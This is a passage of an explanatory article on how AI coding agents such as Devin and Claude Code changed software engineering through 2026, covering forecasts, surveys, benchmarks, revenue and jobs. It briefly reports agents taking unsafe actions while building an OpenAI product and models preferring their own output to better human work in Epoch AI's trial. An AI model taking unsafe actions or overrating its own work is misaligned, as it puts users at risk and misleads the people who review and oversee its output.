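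He admitted that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the business logic. He also knew what the product should do because it was his own, and he was using popular technologies that were common in the models' training data. He assumed that during 2026 AI would become able to write at least 90% of the code for many teams, most likely at young startups and on new projects. He thought people would still need to read the code for mature software or where security mattered.

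Orosz also admitted he had doubted a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Amodei said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Orosz wrote that this "came to pass" in December, when AI wrote all the code that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, contributed to it.

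That was too generous to Amodei. Cherny is one engineer, at a company that sells the tool, and December was three months after the later of Amodei's two dates for AI writing 90% of code. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research doubted that AI was writing 90% of the code even inside Anthropic. Orosz acknowledged Cherny's commercial interest, but trusted him and had seen the same thing in his own work. He also cited engineers with no AI tools to sell, including David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, who had reversed his opinion as the models improved. Orosz chose these engineers because they had changed their minds, so their examples show that experienced engineers could be won over, but not how many had been.

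Orosz was unhappy about being persuaded. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, a section of the article that he also posted on his own site, he wrote that AI already produced his code faster and with similar results, and that it felt as if "something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly".

### Smaller teams and weaker reviews

By late February, Orosz was calling smaller engineering teams "a certainty". In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (2026), he reported that about 20 engineering leaders had said teams were shrinking. One of them, at a 200-year-old agricultural company, said teams of six to ten people were slowly becoming teams of three or four.

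Twenty conversations are too few to be certain that teams are getting smaller, and the same article includes a counterexample. Rajeev Rajan, the chief technology officer of the software company Atlassian, said that teams there were "not necessarily getting smaller" but sometimes produced two to five times as much. Smaller teams also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because a company could halve the size of its teams and double the number of teams.

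Orosz's view of who was at risk had also shifted. In December 2024 he had warned early-career engineers to adapt. Leaders were now telling him privately that mid-career engineers were falling behind, because new graduates got more out of the tools and senior engineers had experience to rely on.

He became more worried about quality during the year. In *Slow down to speed up* (2026), he wrote that developers were opening more pull requests than their colleagues could keep up with, so reviews had become less strict and more changes reached users without a person reading them. Engineers at Meta told him that changes both written and reviewed by AI had caused a recent Instagram outage. But his February article quotes Laura Tacho, a developer productivity specialist, saying that some organisations using AI had twice as many customer-facing incidents, while others had half as many.

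*Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026) summarised an October keynote in which Orosz surveyed the industry again. Agents' pull requests on GitHub had increased ninefold in eight months, and in August they overtook those written by people. Van Eyck adds that at five to ten times the old volume, review had largely become a rubber stamp. If so, some of the new code has not been properly checked.

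### Which tools developers chose

In 2024, Orosz guessed that any successful "AI coding buddies" would come from established suppliers such as GitHub. He was able to check this in early 2026 by surveying his readers, 906 of whom responded. In *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), he reported that Claude Code had become their most-used tool eight months after its release, overtaking Copilot and Cursor. Copilot still led at large companies, which Orosz attributed to Microsoft's skill at selling to them. About 55% of respondents regularly used agents.

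Subscribers to Orosz's newsletter who volunteer for a survey about AI tools may not be typical developers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) is a better check because it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and weighted the results to represent developers worldwide. Between May and July, 39% of them used Claude Code at work and 21% used Copilot, down from 29% a year earlier. OpenAI's Codex had risen from 3% to 16% since January, while Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%. JetBrains was on Orosz's 2024 list of likely winners, and about 9% of respondents used its own AI tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Claude Code's popularity.

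Copilot remains a strong competitor. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, put it ahead of Claude Code by 65% to 50%. But Orosz's forecast had left out the companies that make the models, and they had taken a large part of the market within about a year.

### Devin's growth

Devin is not among the tools JetBrains lists, and little public code can be traced to it. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 136.1 million commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests on public GitHub to agents. Claude Code accounted for 77% of these, and Devin for about 161,000 pull requests. These counts exclude companies' private code, where most of Devin's customers would use it.

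Cognition's revenue contrasts with Orosz's remark in July 2025 that the company had no traction with developers. The figures below come from Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and latest funding announcement (2026).

| Announced | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
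| December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion |

Run-rate revenue scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so it assumes that customers keep spending at the same pace. The totals also include Windsurf, the code editor that Cognition bought in July 2025, but that purchase explains only a little of the growth. Devin and Windsurf together had a run-rate of about $155 million in mid-2025, roughly a ninth of the December figure. Revenue also doesn't account for costs, and the headline of The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* suggests that Cognition is spending heavily as it grows.

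Developers now have more chances to correct Devin, as the Answer.AI team had wanted. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Devin 2.0 came out in April 2025 with an online editor where developers could inspect the agent's work, change files and run tests. In June 2026 Cognition turned Windsurf into Devin Desktop, where developers can manage several agents and edit the code themselves. These changes gave Devin the kind of controls found in coding assistants, whose makers were adding agents to their own products.

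Cognition also uses Devin heavily. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast interview with cofounder Walden Yan, the host said that Devin's share of commits to the company's code had risen from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. By May, Cognition claimed that Devin wrote 89% of its code, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). A commit can be any size, and a person may have planned and reviewed it, so neither number measures Devin's share of the engineers' work. According to the podcast's notes, automatically merging agents' changes without review breaks down after about two weeks.

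Yan's account also helps explain Devin's improvement. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, much of Cognition's work on Devin was removing parts the better model no longer needed. Cole Murray, who built a free alternative to Devin and appeared on the same podcast, said that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could go from a good specification to a finished pull request with very little friction. Orosz had noticed the change in the same two models.

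### From teammate to team

In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage groups of Devin agents on projects lasting days or weeks. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns it to agents, and keeps updating the Android app as the iPhone app changes. Wu told Shao that software was becoming "self-driving", but that people would always decide where it was going.

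Cognition's language about engineers has become gentler. On its home page, Cognition calls Devin "the first autonomous software engineer" but says that the purpose of technology is to expand what people can do "not by replacing meaningful work but by working alongside people". Its claims for the product have grown. Cognition promised a single teammate in its 2024 launch post, but in the December announcement it wrote that a Bot can look after a whole area of a customer's software "the way an engineering team would".

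Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that 14,000 of the bank's engineers used Devin, Shao reports. She said it had made internal development more efficient, and that the bank had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year by bringing work back in-house. The engineers working alongside Devin may have gained from this, but the bank's suppliers lost business. It is unclear how many programmers' jobs that involved, because vendor spending covers more than programmers' time.

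Most customers are not ready to let agents work unsupervised. In Stack Overflow's survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 68% preferred a predictable setup with one agent to a complex one with several.

### What agents can do

In 2024 Devin failed six in seven tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark where the average human fix changed about 33 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described a much larger job, in which he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the port in 11 days. In his October keynote, Orosz compared the 11 days with an estimate of a year and a half, according to Van Eyck.

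Translating a program suits an agent unusually well. The old version defines what the new one should do in almost every situation, and an engineer can run the same tests on both. Building something new involves many more decisions, but agents now do a lot of that work too. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, who said that the company had used Codex agents to build its advertising product for ChatGPT, with no human-written code. OpenAI sells Codex and has a commercial interest in this claim, but Yang also described sloppy code and unsafe actions by the agents. He recommended adopting agents gradually and described engineers as their managers.

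SWE-bench no longer measures this progress well. By February 2026, OpenAI thought even the 500 screened tasks in SWE-bench Verified had lost their value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes, which lowers them.

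Cognition has built a replacement for SWE-bench that addresses another of its weaknesses. METR had found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, the best score was 49.1%, by Anthropic's own model Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition sells a coding agent, but such low scores make the benchmark an unlikely advertisement for coding agents. A benchmark score depends on how hard the tasks are, so these results do not mean that agents fail at half of ordinary programming. A comparison with people would also help, because METR's reviewers turned down some human fixes as well.

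Epoch AI ran a harsher test for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though the best work came fairly close. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

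Epoch's staff are researchers, so the trial is better evidence about research than about maintaining a payment system. But engineers also have to decide which result matters and when a first attempt isn't good enough. If an agent overrates its own work, that is a strong reason to keep a person in charge of deciding whether the work is ready.

### More code than software

Agents have clearly increased the amount of code that developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against the claim that agents mostly produce code that soon has to be removed. It is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful work, because developers with a target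 can split one change into two, and a poor change can stay in place for years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, developers were therefore doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

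Some of that extra work may have gone into better releases, and some may not have reached users yet. But we would expect this gap if writing code had become easy while deciding what to build and checking the code had not. Orosz also reports that reviewers are overwhelmed, which suggests the same explanation.

Averages also obscure big differences between teams. The website skybrian-links quotes a report by Linear, which makes software for planning engineering work. Over two years, teams that connected a coding agent went from 21 pull requests a week to 65, while teams without one went from 8 to 10. The agents can't account for the whole difference, because the first group produced far more at the start.

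### Jobs

Companies are still hiring engineers, though fewer than before the pandemic. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* (2026) cites the venture capital firm SignalFire's finding that large technology companies' overall hiring had fallen by 25% since 2019, but their hiring of engineers by only 11%. If agents were replacing programmers on a large scale, hiring of engineers should have fallen more than hiring overall. The most recent data are less encouraging. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), which used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, while product managers seemed to be doing well.

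A broader report that month, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not from layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

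The report cannot show that AI was the cause, and it covers far more people than programmers. The decline began almost a year before Cognition announced Devin and more than two years before the models that changed Orosz's mind. Higher interest rates, or a correction after companies overhired during the pandemic, could have produced a similar gap. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Still, a lack of layoffs is little comfort to people looking for a first job, because the loss of junior jobs that Orosz had thought possible in December 2024 would show up only as jobs that companies never advertised.
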